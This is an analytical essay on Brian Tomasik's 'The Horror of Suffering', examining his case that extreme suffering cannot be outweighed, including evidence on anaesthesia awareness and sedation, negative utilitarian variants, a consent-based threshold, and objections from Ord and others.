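# Brian Tomasik's "The Horror of Suffering" and the priority of preventing extreme suffering

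## What does the essay say, and how did Tomasik come to write it?

*The Horror of Suffering* is an essay by the American writer Brian Tomasik, available on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. In it, he says that reducing suffering is the highest moral priority, and that pain can become so severe that no benefit outweighs it for the one in pain. A benefit outweighs suffering if it adds enough happiness or other value to make the outcome good overall. Tomasik is mainly referring to extreme suffering, which is so intense that whoever endures it would, at that moment, give up anything to make it stop.

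Tomasik writes that he aims to explain where he is coming from and to help others appreciate why some people feel so strongly about preventing extreme suffering. He does not set out to prove that it should take priority. He starts from things he saw and read, defends his refusal to change his mind, considers at some length how far he should defer to people who disagree, and closes with a list of thinkers and traditions on his side. One argument in the middle, about how agony looks to the sufferer while it lasts, needs to be assessed separately.

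Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of pain. Negative utilitarian views give reducing suffering complete or partial priority over creating happiness. In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) distinguishes three forms. In the pure form, only suffering counts. In the lexical-threshold form, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering above a certain level. In the negative-leaning form, happiness counts, but suffering counts for more. Tomasik adds that he does not know which form he holds, and that the choice hardly matters because all three lead to roughly the same practical conclusions.

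Suffering-focused ethics is a broader term that includes non-utilitarian views. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, describe the core of these views as a foremost priority for reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than mere discomfort. This priority can be a matter of degree. Someone may give suffering much more weight than happiness and still accept that a large enough good can outweigh it. An overriding priority means that no amount of good can outweigh the suffering, and much of the dispute about Tomasik's essay concerns this difference.

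### From ordinary utilitarianism to a focus on suffering

Tomasik came to the view young. In his history of the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, he describes himself before 2006 as "a very ordinary utilitarian" like the philosopher Peter Singer. He thought that happiness was pretty important and that creating more of it was a moral priority, even in beings who did not yet exist. He had been writing philosophical essays since 2003, when a high-school English teacher assigned his class a weekly 500-word journal entry. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, a philosopher whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology. Pearce wrote back asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, and soon reserved a domain for him.

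His view changed during that year as he thought about how awful suffering was, found that Pearce's writing on the subject resonated with him, and met a friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. He began to see that happiness "just couldn't compare" with experiences like torture. He describes this more as a change in how things struck him than as being persuaded by argument. In the essay, he recalls arguing the other side. When a friend told him in 2006 that some emotions are "incomparable", he answered that we have to compare them anyway, since every decision implies an exchange rate. He still thinks that answer is true, but he sides with the friend.

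In 2008, on a friend's recommendation, Tomasik renamed his site from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism. He also had a tactical reason: "utilitarianism" had a bad reputation in many circles, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering. According to his short biography, he graduated from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on search results at Microsoft until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

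*The Horror of Suffering* carries no date, and no source establishes when it first appeared. Tomasik mentions the Foundational Research Institute in it, so at least part of the text dates from 2013 or later. The essay existed by March 2020, when the philosopher Simon Knutsson last revised a page on extreme suffering, Knutsson (2015), that links to it, though he may have added the link earlier.

### Ants, operating tables and sedation

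Tomasik's essay opens with two occasions on which the horror of suffering overwhelmed him. On a walk one afternoon, he saw many winged ants on the pavement, some already crushed underfoot. He wondered whether to move the others out of people's way, but there were too many, and he felt awful at the thought of each painful death multiplied by the number of ants. The example depends on ants being able to feel pain, which he does not argue for here. Later, he says that people trying to reduce suffering still have to answer which computations are conscious and whether to weight by brain size, among other questions. The example is also about the quantity of suffering, while his central claim is about its intensity, and nobody can tell from the scene how intense an ant's pain is.

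Soon afterwards he read about patients who wake during surgery, and he puts their number at 0.01% of the US population every year. According to the news report he quotes, in the Arizona Daily Star, this happens to roughly 30,000 Americans a year, or about 0.01% of some 300 million people. His figure is right but easy to misread, because most Americans don't have surgery in a given year. Among surgical patients, the rate in the same report is one or two in every 1,000, which is ten to twenty times higher.

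That rate depends on how researchers look for cases. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a review of the medical literature, contrasts a national audit in the UK and Ireland, which relied on patients' spontaneous reports and found 1 case in 19,600, with studies that interviewed patients after surgery and found about 1 in 1,000. Both methods find only people who remember being conscious. To find people who forget, researchers use a tourniquet to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm, then ask the patient to move that hand. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), an international study, found that just under 5% of patients responded. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports a later study that put the figure at around 1 in 10, and none of the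 participants remembered the commands. The 2017 team tested most patients within about a minute of placing the breathing tube, so their rate may not hold for a whole operation. A patient can also squeeze a hand without being in pain. Still, if people who forget are counted, 0.01% is probably too low a figure for consciousness under anaesthetic.

*AAGA during induction of anaesthesia and transfer into theatre*, a chapter from the Royal College of Anaesthetists' audit of accidental awareness during general anaesthesia (AAGA), covers experiences from the trivial to something like torture, with distress in about half the cases. Tomasik's witness, Carol Weihrer of Virginia, had one of the worse experiences, though not quite in the way a reader of his essay would expect. She woke while surgeons were removing her eye, and she recalled being "entombed in a corpse". She told CNN, in a story that WTKR's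 *'I couldn't move'* (2014) reproduces, that she felt tugging but no pain. The Los Angeles Times' *Waking to a nightmare* also reports that she felt no pain, but describes absolute terror and screams that made no sound because the drugs had paralysed her. In *Raising Awareness of Anesthesia Awareness*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, however, she describes a painful burning through her body after an injection of the paralysing drug.

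So Weihrer's ordeal was mainly terror and helplessness, and it left her with post-traumatic stress disorder. Tomasik can fairly count that as suffering, since he includes fear and anxiety along with bodily pain in *On the Seriousness of Suffering*, a companion page on the site Essays on Reducing Suffering. But he also guesses there that the worst physical pains are far worse than mental ones, and by that ranking her surgery is not an example of the worst suffering. He writes that he would choose months or years of depression over one minute of burning at the stake.

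His third medical case concerns pain that patients forget. von Delius, Hollweck and colleagues (2007), in *Midazolam-pain, but one cannot remember it*, gave a questionnaire of 12 questions to 115 endoscopists and their assistants at a tutorial on sedation in three southern German cities. Midazolam is a sedative that also blocks memory, and the team's complaint was that hospitals judged sedation by asking patients afterwards whether they were satisfied. They asked the staff instead. Tomasik reports their results accurately:

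- 98% of the physicians felt that patients have pain during endoscopy under midazolam and do not remember it later.
- 92% reported that patients sometimes moan aloud from pain, and 48% reported screaming.
- 91% reported fierce defensive movements, and 75% the need to hold patients down because of them.
- 70% wanted endoscopy rooms soundproof, or well away from the waiting room.

These are percentages of doctors, not of patients. Most of the respondents had done more than 10,000 procedures, and such a doctor could truthfully report screaming after seeing it only a few times. People who attend a course on sedation may also be unusually alert to its failures. Their answers show that such scenes happen, and often enough that nearly all of the doctors had formed a view. The doctors cannot say how common the pain is or how bad it feels, because they infer it from cries and movements. Tomasik writes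 that the finding "may" extend to colonoscopy, and adds one patient's story. She left believing that her examination had gone fine. Later she remembered waking in great pain and screaming for the staff to stop, and her boyfriend thought he had heard her panicked voice from outside.

The sedation cases support Tomasik's position more than the ants or the operating table do. They show that what a person goes through can differ from what they later say about it, and Tomasik relies on this difference when he discounts people who look back on agony and call it worthwhile.

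### Fixed values and modest judgement

Tomasik also fears medical pain for himself. He has dreaded the process of dying since he watched videos about it in high school, and he plans to look into surgical pain relief and euthanasia options as he gets older. Several friends find it parochial and extremely peculiar that he does not want to be open to one day concluding that suffering matters less than he now believes.

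He answers that such a change would be a loss. People's values shift until "yesterday's overriding principle is today's lost cause", and comfort makes this easy. He gives the example of diners in Japan who delight in live sushi without considering what the animal may feel. If other concerns displaced his concern for suffering, that would be "a failure of goal preservation", and he compares it to how altruists would feel if they started spending all their money on expensive cars and mansions.

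This refusal to be persuaded makes more sense given his moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone values. If there were such truths, a person who refused in advance to be persuaded would be refusing evidence. For an anti-realist, a change of values need not correct anything, and the later self has no better claim to be right than the present one. But anti-realism does not require the refusal, which is itself one of his values. His friends could be anti-realists too and still prize an open mind.

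One critic told Tomasik to distrust his concern with suffering because his past experience of it had biased him about how bad it is. The critic compared him to a man who keeps a year's food in the basement because he went hungry as a child. "My moral biases are what make me me," Tomasik replied. He argued that we keep some of the experiences that shape us as values and disregard others, and that without any such biases we might be "paperclip maximizers", the stock example of agents that care only about making paperclips.

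The reply works against the charge that a value is suspect because it has a history, since every value has one. But anyone can use it, including a contented man whose easy life has taught him that suffering is bearable. It also misses part of the objection. The man with the full basement has sound values, since he wants to eat like everyone else, but he misjudges the risk of famine. Similarly, if Tomasik's past leads him to misjudge how bad some pain is for the creature that has it, he is making a factual error, even if the misjudgment is part of who he is.

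Tomasik quotes a better defence from the animal advocate Matt Ball, who writes that he learned from chronic disease what suffering really is and came to see his earlier worries about abstractions as ridiculous. Ball treats his illness as a source of knowledge that comfortable people lack, which gives them a reason to listen. But people can learn the wrong lesson from pain, so this defence also leaves Ball and Tomasik open to correction.

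Tomasik partly accepts this, since he goes on to defend epistemic modesty, by which he means giving weight to other people's views rather than relying solely on his own judgement. He sorts the reasons for it into three levels, the first of which concerns how bad different kinds of suffering are. He might prefer an hour of nausea to vomiting, but others would rather vomit and get it over with, and he should not impose his ranking on them. This kind of modesty does not compromise his goal, and it answers the factual half of the bias objection.

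The second level concerns how much suffering matters compared with other experiences. If someone in the middle of a painful event judges that it is worth enduring for some greater good, Tomasik finds it plausible to agree. He is more sceptical of people who make that judgement in the abstract or after the pain is over. Death, for example, sounds to him like a peaceful conclusion, but some terminally ill people cling to life in extreme pain, and he concedes that his own psychology may be the peculiar one. A patient who would rather live on in agony values something else that competes with ending the suffering.

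The last level is about how much weight to give other moral systems. Tomasik is wary of deferring to them, since the same deference might extend to Hitler's. But he thinks that someone who faces overwhelming moral opposition, and whose opponents remain unmoved after hearing the arguments, is more likely than not to be wrong. By "wrong" he means doing something that further reflection would plausibly motivate you not to do. In a footnote, he tells a joke about a driver who is warned by his wife of a car going the wrong way on the interstate and replies that there are hundreds, not realizing that he is the one going the wrong way.

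Goal preservation and modesty are only partly compatible. Much of Tomasik's advice at the last level concerns conduct. He advises against pushing policies that most smart people still regard as evil after understanding the case for them, and recommends trying to win the debate over ideas before putting them into practice. Someone can follow this advice while keeping their goal fixed. But he is also somewhat inclined to give other moral views weight for their own sake, apart from any compromise. If reflection can show that a moral view is wrong, even in his thin sense, then he cannot count it as a failure every time suffering loses its place as his priority. On a charitable reading, he rejects changes to his goal that come from comfort and accepts those that come from reflection. He never makes this distinction, and he would find it hard to apply because he suspects that comfort also distorts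 most people's reflection.

### The traditions he cites

The final part of the essay answers the charge that a special concern for suffering is abnormal. Tomasik admits that most people do not act as if reducing suffering came first, then lists traditions and thinkers whose intuitions lean toward his view. The label "suffering-focused" for such views is recent. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views*, a successor to Tomasik's list, that the term is its own and covers views scattered across several fields. Many of the people on the list would agree with Tomasik less than their inclusion suggests.

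Tomasik starts with Buddhism, which by his count has 350 to 550 million followers. He summarises it as teaching that life is suffering and that the goal is to escape. In a footnote he cites *Consequences of Compassion*, a study of Buddhist ethics, for the view that the Indian Buddhist thinker Shantideva might share a negative utilitarian's goals but dispute the means. This is decent evidence that a major tradition puts relief from suffering at its centre. The number of followers adds little, since a person can practise Buddhism without having a view on whether happiness could compensate for torture.

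The Asymmetry, named by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, is the principle that it is wrong to create suffering but not wrong to fail to create happiness. In Tomasik's experience, most people accept it. He may be right, but the principle concerns bringing new beings into existence, so a couple can believe that they have no duty to have a happy child and also that their existing child's joys outweigh her illnesses.

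Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, gives the most direct endorsement. In the passage Tomasik quotes, he writes that whatever our other ethical commitments, we should all agree that "in principle" the overall amount of conscious suffering should be minimised. He does not say that this aim must always override those commitments. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) takes up the practical side and derives six logical possibilities for minimising suffering.

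Tomasik (2015) gives reasons of this moderate kind in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* He argues that suffering seems easier to prevent than happiness is to create, and that severe pains in evolved animals tend to be more intense than severe pleasures. Both are good reasons to work on suffering first, but someone could accept them and still think that enough happiness would make up for any pain.

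Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas comes closer to supporting an overriding priority on preventing suffering. The happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, and readers who recoil do not usually ask how many citizens there are. But they may recoil largely because the citizens benefit from the child's misery. Someone who believes in individual rights will condemn this arrangement without ranking suffering above everything else, and may still accept terrible pain within a single life for the sake of what follows. Albert Camus goes further in a line from *The Plague* that Tomasik quotes, asking who would dare to assert that eternal happiness can compensate for a moment's suffering. That is stronger than Tomasik's claim, which is only about extreme suffering, and it is a rhetorical question in a novel.

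In a passage that Knutsson quotes, the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld states the overriding view explicitly, writing that the lifelong bliss of any number of people cannot justify our allowing the lifelong torture of one. Because he writes "allowing", he cannot be objecting only to using the victim as a means, as someone might in the case of Omelas. But lifelong torture is about as extreme as a case can be, and his sentence leaves open whether the same would hold for an hour of torture.

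## Does the sufferer's own judgement show that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering?

*The Horror of Suffering* contains one argument that might persuade someone who does not already share Tomasik's feelings. It starts from how agony looks to the person or animal in it. He gives it only a few paragraphs on Essays on Reducing Suffering and doesn't set it out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

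1. Animals and people routinely trade one kind of welfare for another. An animal puts up with the cold outside its cave to find food, and crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to give up a good shell than a poor one.
2. Past some intensity of pain, the brain can no longer make such trades. All the organism's resources go into escaping.
3. At that point, the sufferer judges that no benefit is worth the pain.
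4. Outsiders cannot feel what the sufferer feels, so they fail to grasp how bad it is. Tomasik calls this an empathy gap.
5. So outsiders should not overrule the sufferer's judgement.
6. So, morally, no benefit outweighs suffering of this kind.

Tomasik states the first four steps more or less outright. The fifth is the point of his warning against brushing off extreme suffering as "an acceptable casualty" of promoting happiness. The sixth moves from what the sufferer judges to what is morally true, and nothing earlier in the argument justifies this. He writes that for an organism in extreme suffering it is "literally true" that its suffering is worse than all possible future pleasures. A critic can accept this as a description of the organism's outlook and still ask why that outlook should settle the matter for everyone else, or for the same organism an hour later.

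If agony destroys the ability to weigh one thing against another, then what the sufferer does next is not a judgement about how much the pain matters compared with other things. To illustrate how pain takes over, Tomasik quotes O'Brien, the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who tells his victim that giving in to the unendurable is an instinct, no more cowardly than clutching at a rope when you fall. A falling man who clutches at a rope has not weighed it against everything else he cares about. Later in the same chapter, the victim begs O'Brien to set the rats on the woman he loves instead. He would give up anything to escape, including her, but nobody concludes from this that her torture matters less than his.

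The evidence for the empathy gap is better. Tomasik's example is Erich "Mancow" Muller, a conservative radio host in Chicago, who underwent waterboarding to prove that it was not torture and came out convinced that it was. He also quotes Susan Sontag's claim that people who have never been through a war cannot imagine what it was like. People do misjudge pain they have not felt, and Muller underestimated it, as Tomasik would predict. But his story supports a higher estimate of how bad waterboarding is, not an infinite one. Muller also gave his verdict after the waterboarding was over, and Tomasik distrusts judgements made in hindsight.

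### The case for moral urgency

Tomasik develops the argument in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, which he wrote in January 2015 and last revised substantially in December 2017. He opens with necklacing, in which attackers in 1980s South Africa put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight. The victim could take 20 minutes to die. He feels that no happiness could cancel this out, and he considers two possible reasons: that extreme suffering is by nature a stronger experience than any happiness, or that the two are incomparable and preventing suffering comes first morally. He defends only the moral claim.

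Tomasik grants that pain and pleasure may be roughly symmetric as processes. Pain teaches an animal to avoid something, and pleasure teaches it to seek something. Both take over attention and make the mind plan how to end or prolong the experience. He also describes a simple learning agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent does not discount the future, it will be indifferent between two rewards of 0.5 and a 0.3 followed by a 0.7, since both pairs add up to 1. If 0.5 counts as neutral, a pain of 0.2 then cancels a pleasure of 0.2. He allows the reply that the neutral point is arbitrary, and that if we put it at 1, everything short of the maximum reward is suffering.

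Tomasik thinks it plausible that a mind could exist that would knowingly accept torture for some immense pleasure. He could have conceded less, since the philosopher Adam Shriver argues in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that pleasure and pain do not contribute to welfare symmetrically. But the concession makes Tomasik's position clearer, because he still holds that preventing the torture is more urgent.

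Tomasik argues that a sufferer's choices depend on when we ask. A calm woman might agree to be necklaced for a large enough reward, but she would regret it once she was burning. He treats the calm woman and the burning woman as two person-moments, each of which is the person at one instant, with her own standpoint. People who have been through torture ought to be better judges than either, but their memory fades. Some do stand by what they felt at the time. Tomasik mentions Dax Cowart, who suffered so badly that even in retrospect he wished someone had killed him. But others look back and call their ordeal worthwhile, and Tomasik cannot fairly count Cowart's hindsight while dismissing theirs.

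He concludes that "there is no impartial point from which to judge" such trades. Everyone has to take a stand, and he sides with the person in the moment of torture.

Andrew McKnight reminded Tomasik that choices are a poor guide to how good or bad experiences are, as addiction shows. We might instead look at changes in the brain, which are presumably not infinitely greater during torture than during moderate pain. Tomasik accepts that, on this approach, it matters less that torture makes people give in. He then turns to a thought experiment that doesn't rely on what anyone would choose under torture.

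### One tortured mind and two blissful ones

Tomasik considers a case in which you are in an empty room with a button that would create three minds, one in torture and two in bliss, with the torture and the bliss about as symmetric as they can be. You could do nothing to help the tortured one. If you don't press the button, nothing happens. Tomasik finds it obvious that you shouldn't press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to support this.

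I think many would, but that would not commit them to his view.

Someone who counts torture three times as heavily as equally intense bliss won't press the button if it creates two blissful minds but will if it creates four. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry, the view that there is no duty to create happy people, has no reason to press it. A test of whether anything could outweigh the torture needs many more blissful minds.

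In the comments under *Against Negative Utilitarianism* (2021), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, Tomasik writes that it would be wrong to allow one person's torture in order to create a thousand extremely blissful people. He begins to have doubts when one minute of torture would produce a googol years (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) of bliss beyond anything humans now feel. He worries that he is not grasping how large that number is, and he gives some credence to a view on which bliss could outweigh torture, though only in astronomical amounts. He would still refuse the trade for himself.

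In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik considers whether people refuse to press the button because the result is unfair, with two minds happy and one in agony. He suspects that more people would press it if it created a single person who alternated between one hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He doesn't think this should change the answer, because during the torture the person wishes not to exist, even knowing that bliss will follow, and that person-moment is never compensated. The argument is consistent, but it only works for readers who already treat the moments of a life somewhat like separate people. Most people think that a later benefit to the person who suffered can make up for the pain in a way that a benefit to a stranger can't. If they are right, it matters that all three hours belong to one life.

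Others may refuse because pressing the button would make them responsible for the torture. In another version, the three minds already exist and the button would make them vanish. Tomasik concedes that fewer people might then prefer nonexistence. He replies that most expected future suffering will come from humans actively expanding computing power through the galaxy, so the version in which you create the minds is closer to the real choice. That is a reason to give that version more weight, but it doesn't explain why people's answers would change. The torture and the bliss are the same in both versions, so people who answer differently are responding partly to something else, such as their own part in the torture or the loss of two happy minds that already exist.

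### Consent as the threshold

Tomasik proposes using consent-based negative utilitarianism to decide where to draw the line. At each moment of the suffering, we ask whether the sufferer would agree to go on so that their later selves can have something they value. Happiness can outweigh the suffering if, and only if, the answer is yes at every moment.

Suppose a woman agrees to an hour of torture in return for fifty years of bliss. For the first twenty minutes she would still choose to continue, but in the twenty-first she would give up all fifty years to make it stop. Under Tomasik's rule, that minute makes the deal a bad one, even though she accepted it freely and even if she is glad of it for the rest of her life. His own example, in a later article on Essays on Reducing Suffering, is a ten-minute ordeal that someone endorses for nine and a half minutes but rejects for the worst half-minute,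 which is enough to rule it out. He applies the same rule to populations. If 99 of 100 new people would be glad to exist and one would wish not to have existed, he thinks it is better to create none of them. Where every option involves suffering that someone rejects, he favours the one with fewer and less intense moments of it.

Tomasik offers the rule partly in answer to two complaints from the philosopher Toby Ord. The first is that negative utilitarians override people's own view of what is good for them. In a remark Tomasik quotes, Ord compares this to declaring mushrooms bad for everyone because you dislike them. Ord makes a related point in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, where he imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. The trade would benefit them all, yet a negative utilitarian may have to forbid it.

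The consent rule answers this when people still endorse the trade while they suffer, because it then permits the trade. The woman who changes her mind is a harder case. Tomasik argues in the article on Essays on Reducing Suffering that we cannot avoid overriding somebody. If Alice wishes she had never been born and Bob is glad to be alive, there is no neutral way to decide whose preference should win, and he thinks the same is true of one person's preferences at different times. A person in torment can object to having such horrors imposed on them, and he admits that the same person, when happy, can object to being prevented from being born. This is a fair reply to the charge that only negative utilitarians override people, but it treats the two sides equally and so gives no reason for the sufferer to have a veto.

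Ord also objects to the threshold itself. If no happiness can outweigh pain above a certain level, but happiness can outweigh pain just below it, then two almost identical pains differ infinitely in how bad they are. Tomasik replies that the jump comes naturally at the intensity where a person would press "Stop" rather than "Continue". This gives a non-arbitrary place for the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the jump there is infinite. A buyer who would pay $100 for a coat but not $101 doesn't think the last dollar is infinitely costly. Likewise, the woman who refused fifty years of bliss might have accepted a greater reward. If she would refuse any reward, that may be because the pain has left her unable to think about rewards, like the falling man who clutches at the rope.

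Tomasik himself raises several difficulties with the rule. Someone who suffers a pinprick for other people's benefit gains nothing from it and so might refuse, in which case the rule would forbid a paradise that required one pinprick. He suggests asking whether that person would consent if they were going to experience all the world's future pleasures and pains, but he concedes that the idea of one brain having every creature's experiences is not quite coherent.

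Animals are a bigger problem for this rule. An adult human in pain can still think that life is good overall, whereas a fish may only feel that this is bad and must stop. In the later article, Tomasik wonders whether that feeling counts as rejecting existence. If it does, nothing can outweigh even quite ordinary pain in a fish, and the rule no longer applies only to extreme suffering.

The strict rule also implies that nearly every human life is bad, because most people have at least brief moments when they wish they did not exist. Tomasik finds this too harsh. On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he describes a weaker version in which each moment of a life is an arrow that points up if the person endorses existing and down if they reject it. The arrow is longer the more strongly they feel. On the strict version, a single downward arrow makes the life bad. On the weaker one, downward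 arrows count for much more, but enough upward ones can outweigh them. He still thinks it unfair to impose more than a fleeting moment of unbearable physical pain for the sake of the rest of a life. But someone who adopts the weaker version has given up the claim that nothing can outweigh such pain, and the remaining question is how much would be enough.

Elliot Olds proposes a variant in which the woman, in the middle of the torture, can choose either to stop existing or to be reset to the moment before she took the deal. Because the reset would restore her exact brain state, she would take the deal again. Olds's idea is that if she prefers the reset, she wants to escape the pain but has not rejected the deal. Tomasik expects that he would choose nonexistence because he would not want the torture to repeat, but he allows that others might choose differently.

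The variant separates wanting the pain to stop from wishing never to have accepted it, which the original rule does not. But a person in agony may not be able to tell us which they meant. They might choose whichever option seemed to offer the quickest relief, without thinking about the torture that would come after the reset.

### The same argument for extreme bliss

Several readers pointed out to Tomasik that the same argument can be made for extreme pleasure. A man might judge that a brief, extreme pleasure is not worth a long period of suffering afterwards. Yet once he starts to feel it, he would, for that moment, accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue. Tomasik offers as a possible example religious fundamentalists who have premarital sex although they believe they may face eternal torture for it, but he notes that they may be acting more to avoid the discomfort of stopping.

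If a trade is wrong because someone in a moment of agony would refuse it, one could argue that a trade is required when someone in a moment of bliss would insist on it. Tomasik calls this view consent-based positive utilitarianism and accepts that it is valid, though counterintuitive. He says he sides with the sufferer because this fits his emotional intuitions about what matters. One could even imagine an agent that would, for a moment, give up all future happiness to save a single paperclip. Tomasik thinks "there is no right answer", which fits his moral anti-realism.

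This candid reply means that the sufferer's judgement alone cannot support the argument. The man in bliss is just as certain, and outsiders are just as unable to feel what he feels. Anyone who accepts the sufferer's judgement but disregards the blissful man needs a further reason. Tomasik gives one elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that people who never exist are not sad about it, while someone enduring torment is not fine. But that is a claim about which states warrant help, and a reader could accept or reject it without relying on the sufferer's judgement.

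The empathy gap also applies to bliss. Bentham's Bulldog told Tomasik that we cannot conceive of how good the bliss of a technologically enhanced mind might be. Tomasik called the point fair and said that experiencing such bliss might change his intuitions, but he would rather stay loyal to those in torment than risk that change. He places new experiences somewhere between learning a fact, which we should generally welcome, and having brain surgery that alters our values, which we should generally resist. That seems right, but it applies equally to torture. Muller learned something from being waterboarded, but worse pain may also change a person's priorities, so their judgement only partly reflects how bad the pain is.

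### Has evolution skewed our intuitions?

Carl Shulman, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, offers an evolutionary explanation for why the worst pains of animals exceed their best pleasures. A fatal injury ends an animal's chance of having more offspring, while a single act of mating brings at most a chance of one pregnancy. Natural selection would therefore have favoured making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. In a 2012 post, he adds that much more intense pleasures are possible in principle, and that in combination with great pains they could be "satisfying on balance". Knutsson notes that Shulman's thesis in that post is about how much pleasure or pain a given amount of energy could produce, and that it leaves out the cost of building the hardware. Critics of suffering-focused ethics have argued more broadly that suffering seems especially important to us because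 our sample of experiences is lopsided.

Tomasik thinks his bias very likely comes from this biological imbalance. He says that if he had grown up in a world where five seconds of the best pleasure exceeded a lifetime's pains, he might have found pleasure more important. He still gives priority to suffering, as he did when a critic attributed this view to his past suffering, but his commitment to the view gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

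Magnus Vinding responds to the objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He argues that even if the best pleasures could be as intense as the worst pains, it would not follow that they matter equally, and that those who assume so need to argue for it. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who reports that he still cannot see how happiness could compete with suffering when the two are similarly intense, or even when the happiness is clearly more intense. This bears directly on the objection, because if the imbalance in intensity explained the intuition, the intuition should weaken when the intensities match. But an intuition formed on unequal cases could persist in equal ones, and Vinding relies on a handful of introspective reports, mostly from people who defend the view.

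He also argues that our limited experience affects our judgement of suffering as well as pleasure, since most of us are as far from the worst suffering as from the greatest pleasure. And evolution may have given us an opposite bias. Metzinger thinks we have a deep-seated drive to prolong our own existence almost no matter what we must endure, which would incline us to believe that the good in life makes up for the bad. These points weaken the case for trusting a belief in symmetry, but they don't restore trust in the opposite intuition, because two biases of unknown size needn't cancel out.

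Finally, Vinding asks what "satisfying on balance" can mean when some moments of consciousness include the judgement that nothing could compensate for them. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering reply, calling the total satisfying overrules that judgement, whereas not creating happiness that no existing being needs or wants violates nobody's preferences. This is a real difference between agony and absent bliss, and it supports not pressing Tomasik's button. It helps less with the woman who agreed to the hour of torture, because she already exists and wants the fifty years.

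## What do critics say follows from giving extreme suffering overriding weight?

Most critics of Tomasik's view argue against the general claim, which Pearce and others share, that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering. They do not mention *The Horror of Suffering*. They rarely dispute how awful torture is, but they find it hard to accept what else follows from giving extreme suffering overriding weight.

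### Three beliefs that conflict

Tomasik found one of the problems himself. In *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, Tomasik sets out three beliefs that attract him:

- Happiness can outweigh small pains. He would put up with mild nausea for extra days with a good friend.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other pain.
- No number of days in heaven could make up for one day in hell, by which he means something like drowning in lava all day without losing the ability to feel it.

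If a day in hell is only finitely many times worse than mild nausea, then some number of bouts of nausea is at least as bad. If enough happiness can outweigh those bouts, it can also outweigh the day in hell. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh a day in hell must therefore reject one of these two premises.

Each type of negative utilitarian gives up one of these beliefs. Pure negative utilitarians deny that happiness can outweigh even small pains. Believers in a lexical threshold hold that some pains are infinitely worse than others. Negative-leaning utilitarians accept that happiness could in principle make up for a day in hell, though it might take millions of years of happy life to make up for one minute of torture.

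Tomasik is tempted by the pure view because, if he didn't exist, he wouldn't mind missing the days with his friend. But even if he adopted it, he would still have to compare one person's torture with a vast number of dust specks in people's eyes, because that comparison doesn't involve happiness.

Tomasik's view that the choice among the three types of negative utilitarianism hardly matters in practice rests on a guess about the future. He supposes that a typical classical utilitarian would expect the future to contain between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. Even as a negative-leaning utilitarian, he would need more than a million times as much to consider the future good. But the three types agree only because he gives suffering so much weight. Someone who counts suffering five times as heavily as happiness is also a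 negative-leaning utilitarian, but would consider a future with ten times as much happiness as suffering good.

Ord doubts that giving suffering extra weight makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If equal amounts are defined as those with equal moral importance, suffering cannot have extra weight. If amounts are measured by their effect on a person's wellbeing, a negative-leaning utilitarian must condemn some trades that improve a person's life. Knutsson (2016) replies that classical utilitarians have the same difficulty. Tomasik avoids it by using a typical classical utilitarian's units. That makes his million-to-one ratio coherent, but it also suggests that he and the classical utilitarian may disagree only about how bad torture is. Ord does not object when classical utilitarians focus on suffering on the grounds that relieving it is often the more effective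 way to help.

### From lava to hot water

The case against infinitely bad pains depends on a chain of comparisons. Tomasik starts with one day in hell at 1000°C and compares it with 10 days at 999°C, then 100 days at 998°C. Each step is one degree cooler and ten times longer, until he reaches 10^950 days at 50°C, which is still uncomfortably hot. Each step seems worse than the one before, and if so, a long enough time at 50°C is worse than the day in hell.

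Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, builds a similar chain by increasing the number of people affected, and names its two premises. Replacement is the claim that things get worse if a pain becomes slightly milder but affects 100,000 times as many people. Transitivity is the claim that "worse than" carries along a chain, so that an outcome worse than a second, which is itself worse than a third, must also be worse than the third.

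Anyone who believes in a sharp threshold has to accept that a tiny difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in numbers. Suppose we could measure pain in units and the threshold lay at 10,000. One person in pain at 10,001 units would then be worse than any number of people at 9,999, even if nobody could feel the difference between the two pains.

Few defenders want to give up transitivity. A man who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up with his original option, three cents poorer. Tomasik (2013) mentions in a footnote that the philosopher Larry Temkin answers such chains by rejecting transitivity, a solution Tomasik calls too absurd to consider.

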